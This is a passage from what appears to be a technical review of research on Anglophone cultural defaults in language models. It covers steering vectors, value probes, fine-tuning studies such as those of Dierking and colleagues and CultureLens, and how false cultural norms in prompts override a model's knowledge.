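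The results varied a good deal between countries. Each country had 25 comparisons, and the figures below are for faithfulness:

| Country | Steering alone: wins, ties, losses | Steering plus the sentence: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19, 3, 3 | not given |
| United States | 10, 9, 6 | not given |
| Russia | 10, 5, 10 | 11, 6, 8 |
| Israel | 5, 10, 10 | 9, 10, 6 |
| Egypt | 5, 9, 11 | 13, 7, 5 |

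Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vectors for Egypt and Israel contain relevant knowledge but don't identify the country clearly enough, so the model needs the sentence as well, but they leave the reason open.

They also argue that models have more knowledge of less common customs than their ordinary answers show. The rarity results support this, but the comparison favours steering, because the researchers chose each country's steering strength by looking for the smallest value at which steered responses outscored prompted ones. A rare detail may also be wrong. When Veselovsky and colleagues steered the same model towards Turkey, it named a Levantine dance as the traditional one, and a language model acting as judge might well accept that mistake.

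### Steering along the axes of the value map

Food and dances are easier to locate than values. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, worked on values directly, using the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They turned ten WVS questions into 600 dilemmas with two options each. Instead of saying how important religion is, for instance, the model has to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers took the logits of the tokens "A" and "B" and calculated

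P(secular option) = e^(logit of secular option) / (e^(logit of secular option) + e^(logit of traditional option))

Posing survey topics as dilemmas with two options avoids refusals, which made up 30% of one model's direct survey answers when the prompt described a country's values in detail. The three models tested, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, have 3 or 4 billion parameters. All three scored as more secular and more self-expressive on the dilemmas than on the direct questions. Their defaults may therefore be stronger than surveys suggest, although a choice between two options also leaves no room for a moderate answer. When 65 people in Vietnam answered both versions, their answers were significantly related on six of the ten topics.

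To build the steering vector, Dang and colleagues ran the model on each situation with one option attached, then with the other, and averaged the differences in activations. They added the vector at the four layers where it had the strongest effect, which were around the middle of the network in Qwen (layers 16 to 19 of 36) and Gemma (12 to 15 of 34), and slightly earlier in Llama. The target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Combining the vector with a detailed description of a country's values brought the models closer to that country's survey results, on average, than either did alone. It also lowered Gemma's score on a general knowledge test from 61% to as low as 53%, while the other two models lost no more than about 3 points.

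Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it with a ratio:

entanglement = size of the shift on the other axis / size of the shift on the intended axis

The ratio was between 0.72 and 0.81, so a one-unit shift towards self-expression, for example, came with a shift of about three quarters of a unit on the traditional–secular axis. Adding the detailed prompt lowered the ratio to 0.53 in Llama, but only to 0.73 and 0.74 in the other two models.

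Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are also related among people, with a correlation of 0.474 between countries. A country one standard deviation higher on one axis is on average 0.47 standard deviations higher on the other. The models' coordinates are on a different scale, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the axes may be more tightly linked in the models than in the world. The choice of questions may contribute. Attitudes to homosexuality count towards one axis and attitudes to abortion towards the other, so a vector that makes the model generally more liberal could affect both. Such a vector would be poorly suited to imitating a country like Russia, which is fairly secular but puts survival values first.

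### A direction for right and wrong

A model's general representation of right and wrong may also affect how it judges customs. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) trained probes on 12 models to tell ethical from unethical acts, using judgements by people in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Each probe defines a direction in the activations, and the two kinds of act were easiest to separate in the middle layers.

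They then gave the models 1,818 short stories about manners from 75 countries and asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. In one, a guest presents flowers with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. The stories don't name the country, so this comes close to testing a model's default standard. A model gets a story wrong when that standard differs from the local one.

The further a story's activations were from the "ethical" direction, the more likely most models were to reject an acceptable custom. The correlation was −0.55 in the assistant version of LLaMA-2 13B. Customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia were closest to that direction, and customs from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were furthest away. The correlation was stronger in the assistant than in the base model for Llama 3.1 (−0.64 against −0.40) and Mistral (−0.70 against −0.50). There was no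 such difference for LLaMA-2 7B, and the correlation was weak or absent in the Gemma 2 models. The difference in Llama 3.1 and Mistral suggests that post-training strengthens the default, but the base models' correlations could also be weaker because base models have difficulty with yes-or-no questions.

Ramezani and Xu see a conflict between built-in ethics and cultural judgement. A simpler explanation is that the probe found a direction for approval in general, which would also predict when a model answers "yes". Their steering test fits both explanations. Adding the direction in the middle layers of LLaMA-2 13B made it reject fewer acceptable customs but also accept more unacceptable ones. The overall score improved, as it would after any push towards "yes" in a model that answers "no" too often.

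Multiple-choice results are harder to explain that way, because a general "yes" doesn't favour one option over another. When the LLaMA-2 13B assistant chose a wrong answer about a named culture, that answer was usually closer to the ethical direction than the correct answer was. The base model showed no such tendency. For example, a model asked how Poles greet each other might answer that they smile warmly and hold eye contact, when the benchmark's answer is a polite nod without prolonged eye contact. The wrong answer apparently looks better because it is polite by American standards.

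### Does location predict how easily a default changes?

Research on individual facts gives little support for the idea that information in the last layers is easy to change and information in the middle is hard to change. *Activation patching* can locate the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact, and editing methods can replace the fact by changing the weights of a chosen layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the two. It found that a layer's importance for recalling a fact explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success, beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

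One reason is that a layer can change an answer without being the source of it. An edit to the last layers could make "put it aside" more likely than "open it" whatever the earlier layers computed, but the assumption that the host is Anglophone would remain in the middle layers. Ordinary fine-tuning can update every layer at once, so it can reach a default held there. School mathematics needed more than a new output matrix, but a very short program was enough to bring out much of the skill.

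The neurons that hold cultural knowledge may also be the wrong place to look for a cultural default. Yamamoto and colleagues identified these neurons using factual questions, and ablating them had less effect on etiquette and values. Other methods found the directions for values and for right and wrong, which may not depend on the same neurons even though both work in the middle layers.

A more direct test would be to ablate the culture neurons and ask about the wrapped present twice, once with no country named and once with the party in Jakarta. If the neurons hold only knowledge, the Jakarta answer should get worse, but the model should still tell the host to open the present when no country is named. If the default also depends on them, both answers should change.

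## How far does fine-tuning move a default?

Developers can change a default without knowing which layers or neurons produce it. They supply the answers they want, and training adjusts whichever weights make those answers more likely. Fine-tuning experiments test whether a default persists and how widely it applies.

### Training on survey answers

CultureLLM (2024) was an early attempt to change a model's cultural defaults by fine-tuning it on survey data. Its developers used reworded World Values Survey questions as extra training examples and fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each target culture. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that these versions did better on tasks unlike a survey, such as detecting offensive language. But someone still has to choose the right version for each user, just as someone has to name the country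 in a prompt.

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct a model only where it fitted people worst. They built 63 personas, each a combination of country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age group and education. Three models then rated the importance of God in each persona's life from 1 to 10, answering 100 times per persona. The models were Gemma 3 12B from Google, Bielik 11B from the Polish group SpeakLeash and Qwen3 4B from the Chinese company Alibaba. (Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the latest WVS wave does not cover.) To compare the ratings with those of real respondents, the researchers calculated

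distance = (1/9) × sum over k from 1 to 9 of |share of people answering k or less − share of model answers of k or less|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when every person answers 1 and the model always answers 10. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% of real respondents answered 10, while Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. The distance was 0.365.

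Bielik's five worst personas were all American, and Qwen's were all Chinese. The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on the most common answers that people matching its five worst personas gave to other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. This came to 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and took less than 15 minutes per model. They did not fine-tune Gemma. The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God, so negative numbers are improvements:

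| Personas | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five targets | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American personas | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak personas | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese personas | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five targets but got worse on 20 of the 23 Chinese personas. The five personas it did worst on after training were all Chinese people over 50. Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the adapter raised Bielik's ratings for everyone. That brought the ratings closer to the answers of Americans and Slovaks, many of whom are religious, and further from those of the Chinese respondents, 52% of whom answered 1.

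Czolgowski and Iyasele still see the gain on the five targets as evidence that Bielik learned something about Americans, because the training examples did not mention religion. Qwen's results make that doubtful. Qwen trained on Chinese answers, yet its ratings also rose for the elderly Chinese persona whose answers the study plots, and its gains on American personas fit the same upward shift. Both adapters may just have learned to give higher ratings. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest other reasons for Qwen's failure, including its smaller size and earlier post-training. Training a model on the answers of randomly chosen personas would help separate these explanations.

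Every prompt in this experiment described a persona, so the experiment tested steerability rather than the default. But Bielik's side effects resemble those in the first run of the invented example, where lowering the constant to correct the default also changed the answer for Indonesia.

*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025) trained models on many countries at once and found a much smaller effect. It used 65 survey questions for each of 18 countries. The prompt named the country, and the majority's choice counted as the correct answer. A model that gives the majority answer to every question scores 100. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, started at 65.55. Ordinary SFT raised the score to 65.99. The best training method, which trained the model on its own reasoning about each country's norms and then applied DPO, raised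 it to 66.90. Putting a description of the norms in the prompt, without any training, raised it to 68.24.

### Training towards one side of a value

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested the default directly by training models on one side of a disagreement and then asking them questions that named no perspective. The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two actions, neither of them wrong, at opposite poles of one of Hofstede's six dimensions. In one, a traveller can fix the whole schedule in advance or decide along the way, a choice that reflects comfort with uncertainty.

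For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of the model towards each pole, making twelve runs. Each run made three passes through 219 to 254 questions, each shown with its options in both orders. For testing, they held back all the questions about work and family and a third of those on the other five topics. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1.

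Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), all three models chose the trained pole on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened for both poles of every dimension, even when the model had initially leaned the other way. By the end, Llama chose the trained pole on 100% of new questions about the topics it had trained on and on 99% of questions about work and family. Dierking and colleagues use the term "default collapse" for this pattern, in which answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective and rarely express the alternatives.

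The training examples all had two options, so the researchers also removed the options and let the model answer in its own words. A second language model rated the position of each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages for Llama over the twelve runs:

| Test | Before training | After 48 steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no perspective named (7 = trained pole) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.09 |
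| Free text, told to take the opposite pole (7 = opposite pole) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.12 |
| Multiple choice, follows instructions towards both poles | 88% | 27% | 0.9% |

The first value is exactly 4 because the runs towards opposite poles cancel out. Each step used one question, so 48 steps are about a tenth of one pass. By then, the free-text default had made about three quarters of its total shift. The model could still argue for the opposite pole almost as well as before, but it was already failing most of the multiple-choice tests.

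These figures come from one training run per setting, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs. The multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B", which had both fallen close to zero in three of the final Llama models. But the pattern was the same in the six models that still gave the two letters a combined probability of at least 80%.

### How a small preference becomes a strong default

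SFT tells the model which answer to give. Reinforcement learning with a penalty, such as PPO, instead looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets how much it counts: the larger β is, the weaker the penalty. If training could choose the probabilities freely, the best solution for each prompt would be

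new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / (sum of the same product over all answers)

For two answers, the sum cancels when one divides one probability by the other:

new odds = starting odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

The difference in reward sits in an exponent, so a weak penalty turns a slight preference into near certainty. Suppose the model from the invented example puts the present aside 12% of the time when no country is named, and raters slightly prefer that answer. The table gives the new probability of "put it aside" for two differences in reward:

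| β | Difference of 0.01 | Difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 18% |
| 20 | 14% | 50% |
| 50 | 18% | 95% |
| 100 | 27% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | almost 100% |

Nothing about the raters' preference changes from one row to the next. Only the penalty does.

The runs on Llama broadly followed this pattern. Dierking and colleagues first trained a reward model on pairs in which the trained pole always won. The typical difference in reward ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, depending on the dimension and pole. After reinforcement learning, the model chose the trained pole by default on 52% of test questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 90% at β = 50. With β at 20 or below, the default tended to stay on the side that the starting model preferred. Llama initially leaned against deference to authority, and the run that rewarded it reached the trained side only at β = 50 or above. A strong enough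 penalty can therefore keep training from changing an existing default. Bhatia and colleagues also cited the penalty to explain why PPO barely changed a model's stances.

The researchers also simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With 25% reversed, the reward model still scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, and at β = 1,000 the default reached the trained pole on 93% of test questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With 45% reversed, the typical difference in reward shrank to 0.01 or less, and the default reached the trained pole on 70% of test questions. Real disagreement would probably cluster on particular topics instead of being random, and a reward model might learn it there.

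However, a strong penalty didn't keep the whole model close to its starting point. The penalty in these runs compared the two offered answers only with each other, so their combined probability could still fall. Before training, the letters "A" and "B" together had more than 90% of the probability, but at β = 10 they had 13%. In free text, the runs with strong penalties were also worse at following instructions than the run with the weakest penalty. This doesn't fit well with the simple account that more pressure always means less steerability, and some of the loss may be general damage from long training on a narrow task.

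To keep a slightly favored perspective from displacing the others, Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty, for moving away from a mix of perspectives that the developer chooses. A separate setting, η, controls its strength, and a larger value again means a weaker penalty. Suppose the target is an even split, the best answers on the two sides differ in reward by 0.1, and η is 5. As β grows, the odds favoring the more rewarded side approach e^(5 × 0.1), or 1.65 to 1, so the less rewarded side keeps about 38% of the answers instead of disappearing. In two preliminary trials, the method moved the default on one dimension to the rewarded pole and brought the mix of answers on another closer to its target. The researchers have not yet tested whether it also preserves steerability.

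### Losing the other perspective

A one-sided default is a minor problem if users can override it by stating what they want. To test whether they can, Dierking and colleagues described one pole in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly, even if it would otherwise recommend something else. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both poles. The SFT runs on Llama removed almost all of the model's steerability. When steering failed, the model chose the trained pole whichever one the prompt asked for.

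The model may fail to give the answer that fits the requested perspective because it can no longer tell which answer fits, or it may be able to tell and still not give it. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers kept the prompt almost the same but asked which of the two answers expressed the described perspective. Llama's success on this recognition test fell from 76% to 11%. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so the researchers attribute only a small share of the loss to a refusal to follow instructions.

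But the test may separate the two explanations less well than it seems to. Both tests offer the same two actions, so a model that has learned to pick one kind of action regardless of the question will fail both. For example, a model that always picks "put it aside" from the two gift options will answer wrongly when asked which one suits a host who opens presents at once, even if it has learned how such a host behaves. The free-text results support this reading. When told to take the opposite pole in its own words, the fully trained Llama still leaned towards the requested pole, averaging 5.12 where 4 is neutral.

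A second experiment further weakens the link between recognition and steering. The researchers trained Llama on American survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, as expected, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. On CDEval, too, the untrained model followed instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so passing that test can't be a requirement for steering.

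The loss is easy to undo. Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, with each pole correct equally often. Recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a small number of steps and finished at 94% and 95%. The models still chose the trained pole by default on 90% of questions. On the political survey questions, steerability rose to 66%, higher than before any training, while the default again hardly moved.

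The researchers point out that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so the model may have learned a skill that carries over directly from recognition to steering. The training forces it to read the description before choosing, which steering also requires. The recovery was also flawed. In the run towards short-term orientation, the share of default answers at the trained pole dropped to 35%, and about 13% of all free-text answers were unusable. Still, so little training is unlikely to have taught the model the opposite perspective from nothing, so most of what it needed had probably survived.

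DPO on GPT-4.1 mini shows that a default can change without much loss of steerability. The default moved almost completely to the trained pole at every strength of training, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest. Measuring only the default would have shown no difference between these models. A developer who wants to correct an Anglophone default therefore has good reason to stop early or keep the penalty strong, and to test throughout training with prompts that name a country.

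### Other topics and other languages

Training Llama on questions about education, wellness or the arts moved its default just as far on questions about work and family. This is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can change a default well beyond the training examples. If Llama had a separate default for each topic, its advice about families should not have changed. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the training acts on the underlying value rather than on particular answers.

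The questions for all seven topics came from the same source, though, and follow the same pattern. A model could do well on new questions by learning to choose whichever action mentions the group, or whichever sounds more cautious. Free-text answers also shifted, which makes such a shortcut less likely because there are no options to compare, but the free-text prompts still describe the same kind of scenario. The researchers limit their claims to the benchmark.

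Broad reach is also a risk, because a developer who trains a model to put presents aside might make it more reserved in general, even where nobody asked for that. Dierking and colleagues tested each model only on the dimension it had trained on, so their results can't show whether, say, training towards collectivism also makes a model more deferential to authority. The steering experiments on the Inglehart–Welzel map suggest that such side effects are possible, since pushing a model along one axis also moved it far along the other.

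Whether such changes carry over to other languages is less clear. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) studied this in *The Echoes of Multilinguality* with mT5, a family of small models that fill in missing words. They used 237 WVS questions that Arora and colleagues had turned into sentences with a gap, such as "It is ... to do interesting work", and compared the probabilities of two fillers for each, here "important" and "unimportant". They did this in 13 languages, before and after fine-tuning the smallest model (300 million parameters) on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The text came from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, and they also tried English news articles.

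Fine-tuning in one language changed answers in others. Training on just 2,000 sentences changed 7% to 35% of the answers when the text came from Wikipedia or the news, and 9% to 43% when it was religious. But the changes depended more on the test language than on the training text. Whatever the training text, answers in Farsi changed most, and the same questions tended to change within each test language. Only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language.

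To find the cause, Choenni and colleagues estimated which training sentences contributed most to each change. If the meaning of the text mattered, the Korean and Russian versions of the same Bible verse should often have caused the same change, but fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. The researchers conclude that the content of the text may not be the main reason for the shifts.

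The training seems to have disturbed weakly held answers more than it transferred values. Models of different sizes in the mT5 family agreed on only about 80% of the questions, and their answers correlated poorly with people's both before and after training. A larger assistant with a stable default might behave differently. The steering vectors that Veselovsky and colleagues built from English prompts also worked in other languages, which suggests that fine-tuning could change a default in several languages at once if it acts on the same middle layers. Testing this would require repeating the one-sided training in English and asking the same neutral questions in other languages, such as Turkish and Korean.

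### Does a fast flip mean that the default was shallow?

A default that reverses within a few dozen examples is shallow in the sense that it doesn't persist. But the speed of the reversal also depends on the training signal. In these experiments, every example in a given run pushed the model towards the same pole, so one general shift was enough to fit them all, like lowering the constant in the invented example. Enough examples pointing the other way will eventually reverse even a strong preference, so a reversal alone is only weak evidence that the default was shallow.

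The survey training on 18 countries was a much harder task. Wang and colleagues appear to have trained one model on all the countries, whose majority answers often conflict, so the model had to learn which answer goes with which country. Training on about 1,170 examples moved the score by little more than a point. The two experiments used different models, training settings and measures, and were not designed to be compared. Still, they fit the idea that it is easy to teach a model one leaning but much harder to teach it when to use each of several.

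The choice of questions also made a fast flip more likely. Mostly English training text contains many arguments both for planning a trip in detail and for keeping it flexible, so fine-tuning only had to change which of two already learned answers the model favored. If a model has barely learned a custom, it may not have a second answer to switch to.

A better measure of depth would be how much more training it takes to reverse a default than to reinforce it. Dierking and colleagues trained towards both poles, so their results allow a rough comparison. In the five dimensions where Llama started with a clear preference, it lost steerability faster when SFT pushed against that preference than when SFT reinforced it. The original default evidently did not prevent the reversal, but it seems to have made the reversal more damaging to steerability.

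## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

Fine-tuning may remove a model's assumption of an Anglophone host or only override it. Researchers have to compare the model's internal states before and after training to find out which, and very few have done this for culture. CultureLens (Arif et al.) provides the most detailed comparison because it measured defaults, internal states and the effects of fine-tuning on the same scenarios.

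### One scenario, several prompts

CultureLens has 9,261 scenarios based on customs from 75 countries. The customs come from the Cultural Atlas, a website of country profiles hosted by the Australian broadcaster SBS. For each custom, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a situation and a question that don't name the country. It also wrote sentences that the researchers can add to the prompt. For the birthday present, one sentence places the party in Indonesia, one states the true norm (hosts don't open gifts on receiving them), and one states a false norm (hosts open them at once). In 3,495 scenarios, another sentence gives a value behind the custom, such as avoiding offence.

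Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B gave free-text advice on every scenario. Two other language models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom, without seeing which sentences the prompt had included. Their labels agreed with those of human annotators about 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the custom:

| Added to the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
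|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

### What the models assume when no country is named

When the country was not named, the models scored 22 to 26 points higher on the five Anglophone countries than on the other 70. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also read 45 answers that got a non-Anglophone custom wrong. All but one recommended a specific behaviour that conflicts with the custom, and the advice consistently favoured directness, punctuality and egalitarianism. Examples included addressing colleagues by their first names and treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional.

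To look for this default inside the models, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. They did this with and without the sentence naming the country, and calculated

shift = length of (state with country − state without country) / length of state without country

If a model already assumes an American host, telling it that the party is in the United States should change little. The United States did have the smallest average shift of all 75 countries in all three models, at 52% to 73% of the average for non-Anglophone countries. Canada and the United Kingdom had shifts among the four smallest in every model, but New Zealand ranked 31st in Gemma. The default therefore seems to centre on the United States rather than being shared equally by all English-speaking countries.

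The more a country's name shifted the model's internal state, the more it improved the advice for that country, with rank correlations of .56 in Llama, .49 in Gemma and .65 in Qwen. Without the Anglophone countries, the correlations were still .40 to .59.

This is some of the best evidence that the default is part of how the model represents the situation before it starts to answer. But each country's shift comes from that country's own scenarios, so differences between the scenarios could contribute to the shift. Putting all 75 country names into the same scenarios would give a cleaner test.

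### When the prompt is wrong about a country

When the prompt included a false norm along with the country, the share of matching answers fell by 32 to 47 points, to below the share the models achieved with no information. For example, Llama answered that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite when the prompt named only the country, but impolite when the prompt also included that false norm. Arif and colleagues use the term "resistance" for cases where the model gives the correct advice despite the false norm.

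Naming the country along with the false norm lowered resistance from 28% to 18% of answers in Llama and from 26% to 17% in Gemma. How the norm was presented mattered far more. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, no model resisted in more than 8% of answers. When the user added a sentence of doubt, resistance rose to 43% in Llama, 60% in Gemma and 91% in Qwen. A retrieved document that contains an error is therefore a particular risk, because it looks like a guide.

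### Cutting off the false norm

To find out where the false norm takes effect, the researchers used attention knockout. Because a model reads earlier tokens through attention, blocking attention can cut one sentence off from the answer:

1. The researchers give the model the situation, the country and the false norm.
2. In the layers they have chosen, they set the attention from every position after the user's message to the norm's tokens to zero.
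3. The model writes its answer, and the judges compare it with the documented custom.

The test leaves the norm in the prompt and removes only its direct path to the answer. Repeating it at different layers shows which layers that path runs through.

Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers also used norm erasure. After a chosen layer, they replaced the activations at the norm's tokens with the average activations of the situation text. This removes the norm from those positions in later layers, but leaves anything that other positions have already copied from it. If erasing the norm after layer 8 restores the correct answer but erasing it after layer 16 doesn't, the model must have copied most of what it needed from the norm to other positions between those layers.

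The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 400 scenarios for Llama and Gemma and on 200 for Qwen. The middle layers are 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama and 18 to 23 of 48 in Gemma. In Qwen, which has 64 layers, the researchers erased the norm at layer 24 or 36.

| Intervention | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 58.0 | 66.5 | not possible |
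| Norm blocked in the middle layers | 47.0 | 59.0 | not possible |
| Norm erased before the middle layers | 61.0 | 68.2 | 76.5 |
| Norm erased after the middle layers | 26.2 | 21.8 | 54.5 |
| Norm never stated | 58.8 | 68.0 | about 75 |

Blocking the norm in a few middle layers recovered 73% of the full effect in Llama and 86% in Gemma. Blocking it in the same number of later layers recovered almost none. Each layer's attention consists of separate units called heads. In Llama, blocking the norm in eight of the middle layers' 128 heads worked as well as blocking it in all 128. In Gemma, blocking it in the best eight heads recovered only a fifth of the middle layers' effect.

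The models learned true and false norms at the same depth, so nothing at this stage seems to filter out the false ones.

On scenarios that the models had answered correctly from the country alone, Llama still got 25.5% right and Gemma 17.6% when the prompt contained the false norm. Blocking the norm in all layers raised these figures to 88.9% and 85.7%. On scenarios that the models had got wrong from the country alone, blocking the norm raised the share of correct answers to only 13.9% for Llama and 25.8% for Gemma.

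Arif and colleagues' experiment shows that the false norm leaves the model's information about the country usable. When they blocked the norm in only four of Llama's layers, leaving it readable in the other 28, the model gave the correct answer in 66% of the scenarios it knew. They conclude that the correct answer was available throughout and that the norm displaced it without removing it. That goes a little too far, because the model may not work out the correct answer at all while it is following the norm. A prompt can't delete knowledge from the weights, and a model that can't read the norm is in nearly the same position as one that never received it.

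### A signal that norm and country don't fit

A model could also contain information about the conflict and not act on it. To test this, the researchers calculated what the state contains only because the country and the norm appear together:

interaction = state with both − state with country only − state with norm only + state with neither

The interaction would be zero if the model only added the effect of the norm to the effect of the country. The researchers calculated the interaction for the true and the false norm of each scenario, then averaged the difference between the two across scenarios to get a direction. The conflict signal is how far a prompt's interaction lies along that direction.

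They scored the signal by its AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with a false norm has a higher signal than one with a true norm. Chance is .5 and perfect separation is 1. In the untrained models, the signal scored .69 (Llama), .67 (Gemma) and .85 (Qwen), so it contained some information about which norms were false. But it predicted poorly whether Llama and Gemma would resist (.575 in both) and did better for Qwen (.731), the model that resisted most.

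### Training on the same scenarios

Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned each model in two ways, using LoRA and 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries. They kept eight other countries for testing, including Indonesia. In plain SFT, every prompt named only the country, and the target answer followed the documented custom. Mixed SFT added prompts with values, true norms and false norms. When the norm was false, the target answer corrected it before giving advice.

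The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the custom, first for new scenarios from the training countries and then for the eight unseen countries:

| Model and training | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 58.6 / 60.2 | 93.3 / 91.5 | 17.3 / 17.1 |
| Llama, plain SFT | 70.4 / 67.0 | 99.6 / 99.5 | 5.7 / 6.3 |
| Llama, mixed SFT | 70.1 / 68.2 | 86.9 / 85.5 | 85.4 / 85.9 |
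| Gemma, untrained | 63.9 / 62.5 | 93.5 / 93.8 | 16.8 / 15.7 |
| Gemma, plain SFT | 73.9 / 70.5 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| Gemma, mixed SFT | 71.5 / 70.4 | 88.5 / 86.9 | 87.6 / 87.8 |
| Qwen, untrained | 73.7 / 73.7 | 95.2 / 95.3 | 40.8 / 47.3 |
| Qwen, plain SFT | 78.2 / 77.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 15.3 / 18.3 |
| Qwen, mixed SFT | 76.8 / 74.4 | 90.0 / 88.8 | 92.4 / 93.4 |

When the prompt gave only the country, plain SFT improved advice by 4.5 to 11.8 points for the training countries. But it also made the models follow false norms even more often, because its training prompts contained nothing false and so didn't train the models to reject false information. Mixed SFT raised resistance to false norms to between 85% and 93%, including for unseen countries, but the models followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before training.

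More than half of the improvement from plain SFT carried over to countries that the training never mentioned. Some of that could come from customs that neighbouring countries share. But a further test on Llama, with the country removed from the prompt, suggests a broader change. The figures for a named country below combine the seen and unseen countries, weighted by the number of scenarios:

| Llama's training | No country named | Country named | Gain from naming it |
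|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 59.2% | 16.1 points |
| Plain SFT | 64.6% | 69.0% | 4.4 points |
| Mixed SFT | 63.6% | 69.3% | 5.7 points |

Every training prompt named a country, yet the answers to prompts with no country improved most, by about 21 points. So most of what Llama learned doesn't depend on knowing the country. It may have acquired a new default, closer to the customs of the 70 non-Anglophone countries that make up most of the benchmark. It may also have learned to recommend one behaviour instead of listing several, which would improve its score whatever its default.

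If the default did move, an American who doesn't name a country might now get worse advice. The published results for the trained models don't separate Anglophone countries from the rest, so we can't tell whether this happens.

### What changed in the activations

The researchers repeated two of their internal measurements after training. They recalculated the conflict signal, and they erased the norm again to see how strongly the answer depended on it. For the second measurement they used the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the answer the false norm supports. Each cell shows the untrained model, plain SFT and mixed SFT, in that order:

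| Measurement | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict signal (AUROC) | .69 → .73 → .95 | .67 → .72 → .94 | .85 → .87 → .98 |
| Rise in margin when the false norm is erased | 12.7 → 11.8 → 7.1 | 20.0 → 12.8 → 7.2 | 8.6 → 10.6 → 4.7 |
| Share of the knockout effect from the middle layers | 52% → 51% → 25% | 49% → 37% → 3% | not measured |

After mixed SFT, the signal separated true from false norms almost perfectly, and the answer depended less on the false norm. The difference arose in the early and middle layers, where the models take in most of the norm before fine-tuning, while the later layers behaved much as before. So although this training used only a small adapter, it did more than add a correction at the output. The sizes of the changes are less certain, because fine-tuning alters the scale of the margin and each model had only one adapter of each kind.

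Plain SFT hardly changed any of these measurements in Llama, even though it greatly improved the answers to prompts with no country. Both results can hold because the measurements concern stated norms, not the default. To test the default, Arif and colleagues would have had to repeat their measurement of how far naming each country shifts the model's state, this time on the trained models. They did not, so it remains unknown whether naming the United States still shifts a trained model's state the least.

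### Is knowledge harder to train than the use of evidence?

Arif and colleagues interpret their results to mean that training can teach a model to resist false norms, but that its knowledge of each country's norms remains the limit. When given only the country, every model scored below 79% on advice, whichever method was used. They also think the models have the right knowledge but don't use it, and need to weigh it differently against the prompt.

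But the high resistance can't come from knowledge of the country alone. After mixed SFT, Llama was right 85% of the time when the prompt stated a false norm and only 70% of the time when it stated no norm. The false norm apparently helped, presumably because it shows which behaviour the question is about, and a model that has learned to reject the stated norm only has to recommend the opposite.

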